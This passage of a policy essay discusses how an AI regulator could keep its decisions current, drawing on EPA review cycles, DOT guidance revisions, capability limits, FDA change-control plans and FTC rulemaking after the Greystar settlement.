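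**Scheduled review.** Congress requires the Environmental Protection Agency to re-examine its main air quality standards every five years. According to McGarity, the agency has rarely finished a review without being forced to by a lawsuit, and by the time it completes one it is well into the next. A five-year cycle would be too slow for AI, and a shorter one would soon overwhelm a small agency. If a regulator published 12 decisions a year and reviewed every old one annually, with each review taking a quarter as much work as a new decision, then in the fifth year reviewing the 48 old decisions would take as much work as making the 12 new ones.

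The Department of Transportation had revised 56% of its significant guidance, mostly because aircraft inspectors and airlines kept finding things that needed changing. Its record suggests that an AI regulator would do better to reopen a decision only when an incident report, a new test result or a developer's question gives it a reason to.

**Capability limits.** A decision could state the most capable model it covers. One advantage over an expiry date is that the limit follows the actual pace of progress. The decision would remain valid if progress stalled, and would stop applying as soon as a new model exceeded the limit. But somebody has to measure capability, which METR says is getting harder. A developer that wanted to stay under the limit would also have a reason to test its model less thoroughly. The regulator should therefore add limits that are easier to check, such as whether the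 model can use the internet or run overnight without supervision.

Medical device law has a related tool. Since December 2022, the FDA has been able to approve a plan for future changes along with the device itself. The plan describes what the manufacturer expects to change in its software and how it will test each change. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, but it needs a fresh review for anything significant outside the plan. A frontier developer could propose a similar plan for minor model updates. The approach suits improvements that a company can predict, but those are not usually the ones that worry people.

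**Turning settled cases into rules.** Once several cases have produced the same answer, the regulator can write it into a rule. The FTC may be about to do this with rental fees. In December 2025 it settled with Greystar, the country's largest manager of rental housing, over advertised rents that left out compulsory charges. Mufarrige expects a rule to cover the practices alleged in that case. The FTC's statute encourages this sequence, because earlier orders can help show that a practice is widespread. Rulemaking would also let landlords and tenants who had no part in the Greystar case comment.

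The rule itself may then become hard to change. McGarity notes that an agency that has struggled through one rulemaking has every incentive to leave the result alone. An AI regulator should therefore put into rules only what it expects to last, such as a duty to monitor risky tests or a deadline for reporting incidents. It can keep the numbers in published decisions that the rule refers to, where officials can change them in weeks. Car safety suggests waiting to write a rule until most companies already do what it would require. NHTSA's later rules survived because most manufacturers had already adopted what they required. An AI rule written at that stage would bind companies that had ignored the published cases, though it would not push the leading developers any further.
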